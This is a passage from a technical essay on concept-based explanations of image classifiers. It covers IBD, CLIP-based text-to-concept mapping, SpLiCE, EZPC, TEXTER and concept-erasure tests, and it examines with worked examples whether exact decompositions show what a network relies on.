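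Zero-shot classifiers avoid this difficulty, but their explanations are less informative. Each class's weight vector is itself a text vector, so word vectors fit it well. But decomposing the vector for "topiary garden" into "hedge" and "sculpture" describes how the text encoder relates those phrases. Replacing the image encoder with random numbers would not change the coefficients. Images affect only the contributions, which are each coefficient multiplied by the dot product of its word vector and an image's vector.

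### Mapping another network into CLIP's space

Most image classifiers have no text encoder, and their feature spaces have nothing to do with CLIP's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connect the two with a linear map. They run the same images through both networks and look for the matrix $M$ and constant vector $m$ that best predict CLIP's vector from the other network's feature vector:

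$$\min_{M, m} \; \sum_i \lVert M a_i + m - c_i \rVert^2.$$

Fitting the map takes only about a fifth of ImageNet's training images, without their labels, and leaves both networks unchanged. Moayeri and colleagues tested the map on ResNets and ViTs, some trained with class labels and some without. For many pairs of networks, it predicted over 60% of the variation in the target network's features.

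The researchers tested whether the mapped features keep their meaning by using them for zero-shot classification with CLIP's text vectors. On a task with 17 classes, ViTs trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. On handwritten digits, most networks barely beat chance, perhaps because classifying ImageNet images rarely requires telling a three from an eight. Most networks classified plain colour swatches better than CLIP itself, but that test had only 11 images, one per colour. In a separate test on photographs with 28 labelled attributes, the average AUC was 0.8, and colours were the least reliable.

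The map also turns any word into a concept vector for the other network. The dot product of a text vector $t$ with the mapped features is

$$t \cdot (M a + m) = (M^{\top} t) \cdot a + t \cdot m,$$

so $q = M^{\top} t$ is a direction in the network's own feature space, and IBD could use it as it uses the vectors learned from Broden. Because the map comes from least squares, $M^{\top} t$ is also the vector we would get by fitting a linear detector directly to CLIP's readings for that word. CLIP has taken over the job of the annotators. Someone still has to choose the images, and the detector can still pick up whatever tends to accompany the concept in them. If skis and snow usually appear together, the vector for "snow" may partly detect skis.

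Moayeri and colleagues found some evidence that the vector for "in snow" does more than recognise classes that people usually photograph in snow. Within those classes, the images that matched "in snow" least were the ones not taken in snow, and a vector that only recognised the class would not have separated them from the rest.

A larger vocabulary can't overcome the limit set by the size of CLIP's space. The CLIP embeddings in these experiments have 512 entries, so the vectors $M^{\top} t$ for all possible words lie in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions, while a ResNet-50's feature space has 2,048. A random class weight vector would on average have at least 75% of its squared length outside that subspace. Real weight vectors may have less outside it, but adding words can't reduce that part of the residual.

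A small ViT has the opposite problem, because its features have fewer entries than CLIP's vectors and give the map too little information to predict every entry. Moayeri and colleagues tried training the map to classify ImageNet images correctly instead of reproducing CLIP's vectors. For ViTs, this raised zero-shot accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on tasks related to ImageNet and lowered it by 7.7 points on other tasks. The map had learned the ImageNet classes at the expense of other concepts that an explanation also needs.

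### Translating class weights into words

Moayeri and colleagues also sent the class weight vectors for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in three networks through the map and turned the results into words. They used ZeroCap, an existing captioning method that steers the language model GPT-2 towards a given CLIP vector. They had it complete the phrase "Image of a" with a single word, so each class gets one word instead of a weighted sum.

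They had to rescale the weight vectors first. A classifier's decisions depend on how its weights compare between classes, so the weights can be much smaller or larger than typical features, and the map had learned only from features. They multiplied the weight vectors by one constant so that their entries varied as much as the features do. This greatly improved the resulting words, especially for transformers.

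The constant $m$ helps explain why scale matters. Suppose that $M$ leaves vectors unchanged and $m = (1, 1)$. Two class vectors, $(0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.2)$, are at right angles, but the map sends them to $(1.2, 1)$ and $(1, 1.2)$, whose cosine is 0.98. They would probably get the same word. If we multiply the class vectors by ten before applying the map, the results are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, whose cosine is 0.6.

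Crowd workers then compared each word with pictures of the class:

| Network | Describes the main object | Describes it or a similar object | Describes anything common in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, a transformer | 69.5% | 84.6% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.4% | 88.4% | 95.1% |
| DINO ViT, trained without labels | 60.5% | 76.5% | 92.2% |

Moayeri and colleagues emphasise the last column, whose figures look too high. In a random sample of classes, the words for Swin include "previously" for a pot pie, "swarm" for a poncho, "replica" for a Maltese dog and "3" for a ballpoint pen. Two workers judged whether each word was related to the images, and they agreed 88.9% of the time. Two people who said "related" at the same rates without looking at the images would agree 88.6% of the time, so the workers hardly agreed on which words were unrelated. The figures for the main object are more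 believable, and they show that the map carries a lot of information about the class.

In about 10% of cases, workers said the word described something else in the pictures. For "water tower", the DINO ViT's word was "freeway". Moayeri and colleagues think such words may be signs of a spurious feature, but the words could also come from the map or from GPT-2. To find out, one could remove the freeway from the picture and check whether the class score falls.

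For a weighted sum, there is a further problem, which rescaling doesn't solve. The map is for features, and weights have to change in a different way if the scores are to stay the same. Suppose that $M$ doubles the first feature and halves the second, and that $w = (1, 1)$. Sending $w$ through the map gives $(2, 0.5)$. But the weights that reproduce the original score from the mapped features are $(0.5, 2)$, because

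$$(0.5, 2) \cdot (2a_1, 0.5a_2) = a_1 + a_2.$$

The two answers rank the features in opposite order. In general, the weights $w'$ in CLIP's space must satisfy $M^{\top} w' = w$. The vector $M w$ instead describes an image whose features point along $w$, a kind of ideal picture of the class. Captioning that image is reasonable, but the components of $M w$ aren't the coefficients of the class score.

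One could explain the score by decomposing $w$ directly into the vectors $M^{\top} t$. Moayeri and colleagues suggest a related approach for future work, looking for a map that makes the network's weight vectors equal to the translated text vectors of the class names. This would need no images and might better preserve the original classifier's behaviour. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) describes an earlier method, ZSNLE, that trains a small nonlinear network to map text vectors into a classifier's weight space.

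### Decomposing the image instead of the class

Much of the recent work decomposes the image's vector rather than the class weights. It writes that vector as a weighted sum of word vectors plus a reconstruction error, as the sparse dictionaries did with learned directions. Each image gets its own list of words, which is the same for every class. The list shows what the image's vector contains, and the dot product of a class's weight vector with each word's vector shows how strongly that word counts for or against the class. IBD instead makes one list per class and uses it for every image.

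SpLiCE is the best-known method of this kind, and its reconstruction error can greatly reduce classification accuracy. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) ran it with its default settings on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder and used the reconstructed vectors for zero-shot classification. Accuracy fell from 53.0% to 30.0% on ImageNet and from 47.4% to 7.0% on the 200 bird species of CUB. Sparse sums of everyday words apparently lose most of what distinguishes one bird species from another. SpLiCE aims for short descriptions, so this isn't a failure at its own task, but those descriptions omit much of the information these classifiers use.

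*Concepts from Representations* aims to find words that preserve more of the information in CLIP's image vectors. It extracts directions from these vectors with a sparse autoencoder, uses language models to name them, and discards names that don't describe visible features or don't help with the task. A greedy algorithm then picks the concepts whose text vectors best reconstruct a sample of images, accepting only vectors linearly independent of those already chosen. Orthogonal matching pursuit approximates each image as a weighted sum of a few of the chosen vectors. The method then trains a new linear layer on these sums, leaving out the reconstruction error.

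On 11 datasets, the resulting classifiers averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a linear layer on CLIP's unaltered vectors. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.89% with the reconstructed vectors and 72.90% with the originals. *Concepts from Representations* takes this as a sign that the reconstruction keeps CLIP's abilities. The results show that the discarded part matters very little to these decisions, but they don't show that the concepts are named correctly, since enough independent vectors can reconstruct any image's vector, whatever their labels.

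The paper's examples give some reason for doubt. "Mix of brown, black, gray colors" is the top concept for both basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and ordinary moles, so it helps little in explaining a choice between them. Another leading concept for moles is "notched and irregular shape", which doctors treat as a warning sign. For a photograph of a Tibetan terrier, the top concept is a dark brown creature with black and white stripes.

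### Explaining zero-shot predictions

Ozdemir and colleagues developed a method of their own, EZPC, that applies the same concept vectors to the image and the class name. Their vocabulary consists of thousands of phrases that GPT-3 had generated for an earlier method. EZPC starts from the phrases' text vectors and adjusts them in training. If $q_j$ are the adjusted vectors, the score of class $k$ is

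$$\sum_j (q_j \cdot c)(q_j \cdot t_k).$$

Each term is one concept's contribution, and it is large when both the image and the class name match the concept. Ozdemir and colleagues don't describe it as a decomposition of class weights, but it is one. The formula is the dot product of $c$ with

$$\sum_j (q_j \cdot t_k)\, q_j,$$

a weighted sum of concept vectors that replaces $t_k$. The coefficients are plain dot products, which count the overlap between concepts more than once, as "hedge" and "flower" showed in the garden. With unadjusted text vectors, the sum can therefore be far from the original class vector.

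Training has to correct this. One part of the loss penalises differences from CLIP's own zero-shot probabilities, and the other keeps the concept vectors close to the text vectors that gave them their names. A number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first part. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, where CLIP scored 69.3%, the results were:

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35.8% |
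| 0.1 | 63.0% |
| 1 | 68.2% |
| 10 | 69.5% |

These percentages, like those for SpLiCE, are harmonic means of the accuracy on classes used in training and the accuracy on held-out classes. The sum approximates CLIP poorly when the vectors stay close to their words. Letting them move away makes the sum match CLIP, but at $\lambda = 100$ Ozdemir and colleagues found unrelated concepts among the top contributions. They chose $\lambda = 1$ for most datasets because the concepts still looked relevant. This trade-off suggests that the directions that reproduce CLIP's decisions aren't quite the directions of the words.

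With the chosen settings, EZPC comes within about one percentage point of CLIP's accuracy on four of five datasets and within five points on the full ImageNet. It adds about 0.1 milliseconds to the 5.8 milliseconds CLIP takes per image, while SpLiCE takes 339 milliseconds because it solves a new fitting problem for each image. Ozdemir and colleagues call EZPC's explanations faithful by construction, which is true with respect to EZPC's own scores. Those scores closely but imperfectly match CLIP's, and two classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree on many images.

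The class name visibly influences the explanations. For a photograph classified as "sea", the leading concepts include a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which is in the picture. The text vector for "hammock" is close to that for "sea", which can be enough to make it a leading concept. If an image has dot products of 0.25 with "waves" and 0.20 with "hammock", and the class name has 0.6 with both, then "waves" contributes 0.15 and "hammock" 0.12, even though only the waves are in the image. CLIP's dot products between images and words often differ by amounts this small, so the image does little to exclude a concept whose text vector is close to that of the class name.

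Some concepts fit neither the image nor the class. The concepts for the cardinal include "a red crest on the head" but also "a pack of dholes" (a kind of wild dog). In a check on indigo buntings, the strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of pictures, while the strongest response to "a red face" did so in 1.7%. So at least some of the adjusted vectors still respond to the right part of the image, though one pair of concepts is too little evidence to tell how common this is.

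### Language as a source of labels

CLIP can also label places in an image without supplying the feature space. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* uses it this way in a method called language-anchored decomposition. For each class, a language model proposes 25 phrases of two or three words, such as "maple neck" for an electric guitar. A filter rejects phrases that contain the class name. CLIP then rates every phrase at every grid position of the training images, with a small red circle drawn on the image to mark the position.

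These ratings form a matrix $S$, with a row for each position and a column for each phrase. If $F$ is the matrix of the classifier's own features at the same positions, the method finds one vector per phrase by solving

$$\min_{Q \ge 0} \; \lVert F - S Q \rVert^2,$$

where the rows of $Q$ are the concept vectors. IBD's detectors predict the label from the features, and this fit predicts the features from the labels. That makes its vectors closer to encoding directions, which describe how the features change when a concept appears. No linear map between the networks is necessary, and the concept vectors aren't confined to 512 dimensions.

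To explain a new image, the method keeps $Q$ fixed and finds the positive coefficients that best reconstruct the image's features. It no longer uses CLIP at this stage. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the classifier's own features determine which concepts remain. However, "maple neck" can have a large coefficient without a high rating from CLIP, so the accuracy of the name depends on how well the vector learned earlier represents that concept.

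The method decomposes image features, and its percentages are each concept's share of the reconstruction. A concept can account for much of the reconstruction and have almost no effect on the class score. In a network with average pooling, a concept's contribution to that score is its average coefficient multiplied by the dot product of its vector with $w$.

On 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet34, the network gave the reconstructed features the same class as the originals at a rate that rounded to 1.000. This test is easy to pass because the concept vectors for "electric guitar" come only from pictures of electric guitars, so the last layer should classify nearly any positive mixture of them as an electric guitar. A version that learned its coefficients freely, without CLIP's ratings, also scored 1.000. The two versions differed in a test that removes the most important concepts and measures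 how far performance falls. The version with CLIP's ratings scored 0.902 and the version without them scored 0.507, while the best rival method, which doesn't name its concepts, scored 0.939.

The reconstruction error followed a different pattern from the agreement. It was 1.48 with 10 concepts per class, 1.48 with 25 and 1.38 with 100, so using ten times as many concepts reduced it by only about 7%. We can't convert these mean squared errors into a share of unexplained variance without knowing the variance of the features. But a large part of the error evidently doesn't come from having too few phrases.

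The method scored 0.954 in the removal test on photographs of the retina, but only 0.418 on skin lesions, which was still higher than its rivals. In the skin lesion maps, phrases such as "irregular shape" mostly covered the border of the lesion and the skin around it, while the network apparently relied on the texture inside. This happened even though the labels came from BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images.

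### Naming only the features that count

A word can describe an image correctly but have no bearing on the classifier's decision. Yamauchi and colleagues describe a photograph that a network classified as a cat. Applying Moayeri and colleagues' map to the whole feature vector yields "cushions", which dominate the picture. Yamauchi and colleagues' method, TEXTER, is meant to isolate the features behind the decision before finding words for them.

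TEXTER ranks the network's features by their effect on the class score and keeps the top six. The ranking uses integrated gradients, which averages the gradient of the score as the features grow from zero to their actual values. If the features feed directly into a linear layer, this gradient is constant, and the effect of feature $j$ is $w_j a_j$, which is a term in the unit-by-unit sum that IBD was meant to improve on. It would help to know what share of the score the top six features make up.

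It then generates an artificial image that activates those six features as strongly as possible, passes the image through the network, and maps the resulting features into CLIP's space. The explanation consists of the phrases with the highest cosine similarity to the mapped features. For the cat, the explanation is "whisker spots".

For transformers, the approach needs an extra step, a sparse autoencoder. Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the artificial image gets the same class as the original photograph. It did in 92% of cases with a ResNet-50 but only 11% with a ViT, because single features of a ViT mix many things together. When they first trained a sparse autoencoder on the ViT's features and ranked its directions instead of the features, the figure rose to 99%. For a ViT trained without labels, it rose from 8% to 89%. With the autoencoder and a linear last layer, the effect of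 a direction is its activation times $w \cdot d_j$, the same quantity as in the dictionary-based sums.

The artificial images therefore preserve enough to reproduce the decision, but TEXTER chooses its words from a narrow set. For each image, it compares 130 phrases. A language model writes 100 of them after being told the predicted class, and a model that can process images writes the other 30 from the picture and the class name. For a cat, nearly all the phrases describe things that people associate with cats. If the network had recognised the cat by something unrelated to cats, only the 30 phrases written from the picture would be likely to mention it. If none of them did, TEXTER would return the closest cat-related phrase.

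## Does the sum show what the network relies on?

TEXTER returns a phrase for every image and IBD returns a list of concepts for every class, whether or not the network uses them. A network *relies on* a concept if the class score would change when that concept changed in the picture and everything else stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues write that "as a vector decomposition, each explanation is faithful to the network". That is a claim about arithmetic. Getting from there to a claim about reliance takes a longer argument:

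1. The class score is a linear function of the features.
2. The class weight vector equals the weighted sum of concept vectors plus the residual.
3. Each concept vector responds to the concept it is named after and to little else.
4. Therefore the network uses those concepts to recognise the class.

The last layer is linear, and the decomposition is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Both would still be true if the vectors had nothing to do with the concepts they are named after.

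### Exact sums with meaningless names

Take the garden photograph with features $(2, 1, 1)$ and a score of 9. Now replace the vectors for "hedge" and "flower" with two arbitrary ones, $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and call them "sofa" and "airplane". The least-squares coefficients for the garden weights $(3, 2, 1)$ are 3 and 2, and the residual is $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$:

| Concepts | Contributions | Residual's contribution | Score |
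|---|---|---|---|
| hedge, flower | 3, 5 | 1 | 9 |
| sofa, airplane | 6.6, 2 | 0.4 | 9 |

The explanation with "sofa" and "airplane" is just as exact. Its residual is as long as the original and supplies a smaller share of this photograph's score (4% instead of 11%).

The sum also stays exact when the labels are shuffled. If the names of IBD's 660 finished vectors are reassigned at random, every coefficient, contribution, heatmap and residual stays the same, but the explanation for a topiary garden may now list "refrigerator" and "ankle". Shuffling the labels of the probe images before training produces different vectors and probably a longer residual, but the terms still add up to the score exactly. An exact sum therefore can't be evidence that the network uses hedges.

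The name "hedge" is better supported than a shuffled name because tests of the concept classifiers give evidence that its vector detects hedges. The decomposition does not provide this evidence. The evidence is also somewhat weak, since the vectors change with the probe dataset and many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain.

### Hedges that always come with lawns

A vector can detect its concept perfectly in every probe image and still mislead. Suppose a network has one feature for hedges and one for lawns, and only lawns count towards some class, so that $w = (0, 2)$. In the probe images, hedges and lawns always occur together, so the features are either $(1, 1)$ or $(0, 0)$. A classifier trained to detect hedges therefore weights both features equally, as does one trained to detect lawns. Leaving centring aside, the vectors for "hedge" and "lawn" are both $(0.71, 0.71)$.

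IBD gives this vector a coefficient of 1.41 and leaves a residual of $(-1, 1)$. Which of the two names it reports is a matter of chance. Say that it reports "hedge":

| Picture | Features | Score | Contribution of "hedge" | Residual's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedge and lawn | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| lawn only | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| hedge only | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

For any picture like the probe images, the explanation attributes the whole score to hedges, and the residual contributes nothing. But removing the hedge would still leave a score of 2. The residual corrects this error only in pictures that contain a hedge or a lawn but not both, so a reader who is shown only pictures like the probe images would see no sign of the mistake.

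IBD is partly protected against this because it uses outlined regions, so a patch of lawn next to a hedge is a negative example for "hedge". But each position of the last grid draws on a large part of the picture, so the vector at the hedge also carries information about the lawn. Methods that label whole images have no such protection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this kind of confusion is common. Hard-to-learn concepts appear often, which they take as a sign that concept-based methods "sometimes learn correlations rather than causations". One remedy they suggest is to generate versions of an image with and without a concept and see how the prediction changes.

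### Removing a concept from the picture

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines what such an experiment should measure. Concepts affect the image, and the image affects the classifier's output. The step from image to output is known, because we have the network. The difficulty is in the step from concepts to image, since hedges, lawns and sunlight depend on each other in the world. The causal concept effect is the average difference in output between images in which someone has put the concept in and images in which someone has taken it out:

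$$E[f(x) \mid \text{do}(\text{concept present})] - E[f(x) \mid \text{do}(\text{concept absent})].$$

The "do" means intervening on whether a photograph contains a hedge, rather than sorting existing photographs by whether they contain one. In the example, photographs with hedges score 2 points higher on average than photographs without, but hedges have no causal effect on the score. Yeh and colleagues draw the same contrast with TCAV, saying that its score captures only an association between the concept and the prediction.

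Some interventions are simple, such as pasting a fixed picture of a car onto a photograph. Removing a hedge is harder, because something has to fill the gap. Suppose that an edit changes the features from $a$ to $a'$. The score then falls by

$$w \cdot (a - a') = \sum_i s_i\, q_i \cdot (a - a') + r \cdot (a - a').$$

This drop equals the stated contribution of "hedge" only if the dot product of the "hedge" vector with the features falls to zero while the dot products of the other concept vectors and the residual's contribution stay the same. Removing the hedge from the picture with a hedge and a lawn lowers the contribution of "hedge" only from 2 to 1 and raises the residual's contribution from 0 to 1, so two of these conditions fail. The result of an edit can therefore contradict an explanation whose arithmetic is correct, which makes such edits a useful test.

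Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, using the image-editing model GPT-Image-1. They paired each of 41 concepts with an ImageNet class, such as "dotted" with dalmatians, and told the editor to remove the concept from 50 photographs of the class while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For four CNNs, they then compared the fall in the class probability with the fall in the concept's importance as measured by Visual-TCAV, an extension of TCAV that estimates how much of a prediction is due to a concept.

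A positive correlation between the two would give some support to concept scores in general, but it wouldn't show that the scores have the right size. A method that overstated every contribution by a factor of three could correlate equally well. Astolfi and colleagues also use the comparison to check the editor, taking a positive correlation as a sign that the removal succeeded. The same correlation can't validate both the editor and the importance scores. Some of the edits also change far more than a single concept. One removes "sphericity" from a golf ball, and it is hard to see how a golf ball could lose its roundness and otherwise stay the same.

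*OCCAM* (2026) removes the image region that its method assigns to a concept, fills the gap by inpainting, and measures the fall in the predicted class's score. It found a usable region in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM, the method behind the indigo bunting example. Inpainting can leave artefacts that themselves lower the score, so the paper also measures image quality, and concludes that degradation doesn't account for the drops. But cutting out a hedge also removes its colour, its texture and its straight edge against the sky, so a large drop doesn't show whether the network relied on the concept "hedge" or on one of these features. The paper excludes only regions that cover at least 99% of the image, so some removals may take out most of the picture.

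Zhou and colleagues report no experiment that removes a concept and compares the drop in score with the contribution IBD assigns to that concept. If IBD's figure for the topiary garden photograph is right, removing the hedges should lower the score by about 21%.

### Removing a concept from the features

Editing the feature vector is much easier than editing the picture. The simplest edit is to subtract the part of $a$ that lies along the concept vector, so that the dot product of the two becomes zero. *Best of both worlds* (2021) describes this as one of several ways to measure a concept's importance.

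In the garden photograph, removing "hedge" with this method changes the features from $(2, 1, 1)$ to $(0, 1, 1)$. The score falls from 9 to 3, a drop of 6, although IBD gives "hedge" a contribution of only 3. The other 3 comes from "flower", whose contribution falls from 5 to 2 because its vector overlaps with that of "hedge". In general, this kind of removal lowers the score by $(w \cdot q)(q \cdot a)$, which uses the dot product $q \cdot a$ in place of IBD's coefficient.

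Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues propose another method in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. It sets the dot product with the erased concept to zero, keeps the dot products with all the other concepts as they were, and otherwise changes the features as little as possible. The new features are

$$a' = a - C\,(C^{\top} C)^{+}\,(C^{\top} a - t),$$

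where the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors and $t$ lists the dot products that the edited features should have. Erasing "hedge" this way gives $(0, 2.5, 1)$, with a score of 6. The drop is 3, which is exactly what IBD states.

The match follows from the algebra. IBD's coefficients are $s = (C^{\top} C)^{+} C^{\top} w$, so if $C$ holds the concepts selected for the class,

$$w \cdot (a - a') = s \cdot (C^{\top} a - t),$$

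and if only concept $j$ is erased, the right-hand side is $s_j (q_j \cdot a)$, its stated contribution. It would be the same for "sofa" and "airplane". This kind of erasure can therefore never contradict an IBD explanation that uses the same vectors, and so it can't support one either.

Ozdemir and colleagues' test of EZPC shows this weakness most clearly. To check whether the leading concepts cause CLIP's predictions, they subtract those concepts' terms from the score and measure the drop, which is the sum of the subtracted terms. They describe larger drops as evidence of stronger causal reliance, but the drops would be the same if every concept had the wrong name.

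*Visual-TCAV* (2024) gradually removes a concept's direction from the feature maps and then puts it back, while tracking the class score. The test covers 49 concept-class pairs, with 200 images per pair. If the method's ranking of concepts is right, the score should fall faster for those ranked as more important. This is a better test than subtracting terms from the sum, because the ranking and the removal use different calculations. However, it changes the direction in the feature maps and not the hedge in the image, so it can show whether the network responds to the vector but not what the vector means.

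There may also be no possible picture with the edited features. To remove "hedge" from the garden photograph, the method that preserves the other dot products had to raise the second feature from 1 to 2.5, and perhaps no photograph has features like that. *Best of both worlds* gives this as a reason not to treat its own removals as causal effects, and adds that even if an image does produce the edited activations, it may not show what the scene would have looked like without the concept. The result also depends on the size of the edit, since no concept seems to matter when the edit is very small and all of them seem to when it is very large.

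### IBD as a layer inside the network

The most direct test of IBD's own vectors comes from Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They used the ResNet18 that Zhou and colleagues had supplied, trained on Places365, and seven scene classes similar to those in the IBD paper's own illustrations. After the last convolutional layer they inserted a "virtual layer", which splits each feature vector into a part that the selected concept vectors can express and a remainder, and then adds the two together again:

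$$a' = C C^{+} a + a^{\perp}.$$

Since $a' = a$, the network's output doesn't change. But the class score now has to pass through the concepts, so one can trace how much of it passes through each. The share of concept $k$ is

$$R_k = (q_k \cdot a)\,(q_k^{+} \cdot c),$$

where $q_k^{+}$ is the matching row of $C^{+}$ and $c$ measures how strongly the score responds to each feature. If only pooling and a linear layer follow, then in the simplest case $c$ is the class weight vector, up to scale. The second factor is then IBD's coefficient, and $R_k$ is its contribution.

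Chormai and colleagues then traced each share back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network one layer at a time. This produced a separate heatmap for each part of the explanation, divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At every step of the test, they took the most relevant remaining patches from each heatmap, filled them in from their surroundings and recorded the class score. If the heatmaps point at separate things that the network needs, the score should fall quickly. The result is the area under the curve of falling scores, so lower is better:

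| How the features are split | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| no split, one heatmap | 3.60 |
| four random subspaces | 3.23 |
| IBD's concept vectors | 2.57 |
| four subspaces fitted to the features alone (DSA) | 2.40 |
| four subspaces fitted to the features and the class score (DRSA) | 2.16 |

Chormai and colleagues' method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), searches for subspaces that each contribute a lot to the class score, preferably in different cases. DSA does the same search without using information about the score, and neither method provides names for the subspaces it finds.

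IBD does clearly better than random subspaces, by 0.66, while the largest error bar for this network is 0.40. It trails DRSA by only 0.41, so with just seven classes, their order is less certain. IBD's result is quite good given that it uses single directions, while each of the other subspaces has 128 dimensions. The choice of classes may have favored IBD, though, if Zhou and colleagues chose their illustrations because they looked convincing.

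This test removes parts of the picture, and IBD could have failed it, so the result is some evidence that IBD's vectors respond to parts of a scene that the network needs. The test doesn't check whether the vectors have the right names. If someone swapped "cage" and "toilet" in the explanation of a jail cell, the heatmaps would stay the same and IBD would still score 2.57.

### Which concepts suffice, and which would change the answer

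We can't tell from a concept's contribution whether the decision depended on that concept. Canizales and colleagues therefore use erasure to find two kinds of explanation. An *abductive* explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are erased. A *contrastive* explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. "Smallest" here means that no concept in the set is superfluous, so an image can have many explanations of each kind.

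The garden photograph, which beats "park" by 2 points, shows how the answers can differ from a list of contributions. Erasing concepts with Canizales and colleagues' method gives:

| Concepts kept | Margin of garden over park | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| hedge and flower | 2 | garden |
| flower | 3 | garden |
| hedge | −3 | park |
| neither | −2 | park |

"Flower" alone is enough to produce the prediction, and erasing only that concept changes it. "Hedge" makes a large contribution but appears in neither explanation because it favours "park".

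Checking every combination of 300 concepts is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that the network's head is *monotonic*, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns a prediction away from the original class. One pass through the head is then enough to check whether a set of concepts is sufficient. Their experiments support this assumption, but it isn't guaranteed to hold, because classifiers also use evidence against a class. For example, a set that seems sufficient while "sky" is erased might no longer be sufficient when "sky" is restored.

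They tested the approach on CLIP as a zero-shot classifier and on ResNet18 and VGG19 networks, using photographs of animals and vehicles and satellite images of land. The concept vectors came from CLIP's text encoder. For ResNet18 and VGG19, one linear map took the features into CLIP's space for the erasure, and another took them back to the classifier. They compared their way of erasing a concept with two others. One writes the features as a SpLiCE sum and deletes the concept's term. The other, LEACE, uses labelled images to find the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

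They looked for explanations shared by all the images that a network treats in the same way, such as the trucks it misclassifies, rather than explanations of single images. One such group often had hundreds or thousands of different explanations, but a few covered most of the images. In each of the four groups they describe in detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image with at least one erasure method. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. For example, "forest" alone was sufficient for many pictures of deer, and "harbour" for many pictures of ships.

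These results are more direct evidence of what the network relies on than a list of contributions is, because they concern the decision and can reveal combinations of concepts. But Canizales and colleagues' own erasure method removes only what the concept vectors can express. Anything else stays in the features, as the residual did in every row of the garden table. "Forest is sufficient" therefore means that "forest" is sufficient together with everything in the features that the concept vectors can't express.

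The concept names are again the weak point. The five most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's correct predictions of "annual crop" in satellite images included "fairy" and "coal". One explanation for "ship" combined "boat" and "sea" with "sausage" and "wreck". The text vector for "fairy" probably overlaps with a direction that matters for some other reason, so erasing it has a real effect even though CLIP is unlikely to be using the concept of a fairy. The paper suggests that VGG19's explanations, which were the most implausible, may similarly be due to the linear maps rather than the network's own logic.

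Canizales and colleagues also found that the most frequent explanations were mostly the same in two random halves of the images, which they consider very unlikely to happen by chance. It is unlikely if explanations are drawn at random from thousands, but the same network and vectors would give similar results on similar images even if the vectors' names had been shuffled first. Repeating the experiment with vectors for unrelated words would show how much of this stability depends on the concepts.

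### The concept sum without its residual

If a network recognises a class by the listed concepts, those concepts should be enough to recognise it. One could test this for IBD by replacing every class weight vector with its weighted sum of concept vectors, leaving out the residual, and measuring how often the predictions match the original network's. This requires no new training or edited pictures. Zhou and colleagues report the size of the residual but not the result of leaving it out.

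ELUDE's agreement figures describe labels assigned by people, not directions in the network, so they don't fill the gap. Experiments that rebuild the features from concepts come closer. SpLiCE erasure, for example, replaces the feature vector with a sum of concept vectors before deleting any concepts. Canizales and colleagues found that this replacement alone often changed the predictions of the VGG19 networks, so they dropped the method for those networks. For the others, they kept only images whose prediction stayed the same after the replacement. Their coverage figures therefore leave out images for which even the full vocabulary was not enough to preserve the prediction.

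The maps into and out of CLIP's space may contribute as much to the failure on VGG19 as missing concepts do. But SpLiCE also lowers CLIP's own accuracy, even though CLIP needs no such maps.

High agreement would also need a control, because enough independent vectors can reproduce any class weight vector, whatever concepts they are named after. It would support the named concepts only if vectors trained on shuffled labels, with the same limits on number and sign, did clearly worse. Even then, the result would be evidence only that the vectors detect something real. If hedges and lawns always occur together in the dataset, it would not show which of the two a vector detects.

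### Finding errors with a correlational explanation

Defenders of these methods can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be causal to be useful. If "airplane" contributes to a crosswalk score, as it did for VGG16, that is worth investigating even if the vector doesn't really detect airplanes.

Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and earlier work had found that a VGG16 used it to recognise the class. Chormai and colleagues used DRSA to split the explanation of "carton" into four parts, and the heatmaps for one part highlighted the watermark. On 100 hand-checked images, that part's relevance distinguished images with the watermark from those without it (AUC 0.909).

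This evidence is correlational, since the watermark could have accompanied whatever the network was using. To test whether the watermark itself mattered, Chormai and colleagues pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the pictures of crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Accuracy on the five classes fell from about 82% to 76%, so the watermark itself had an effect. They then subtracted the suspicious part's excess contribution from the carton score, which raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on pictures with pasted watermarks gained 4.8 points but required making those pictures first.

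The explanation pointed to a possible fault, and the pasted watermarks confirmed it. The "airplane" in IBD's explanation of the crosswalk score also points to a possible fault, but no such test has confirmed it. A reader could test it by adding stripes to a road in an image, or removing them, and seeing how the crosswalk score changes. It is too early to conclude that the network mistakes crosswalks for runways.

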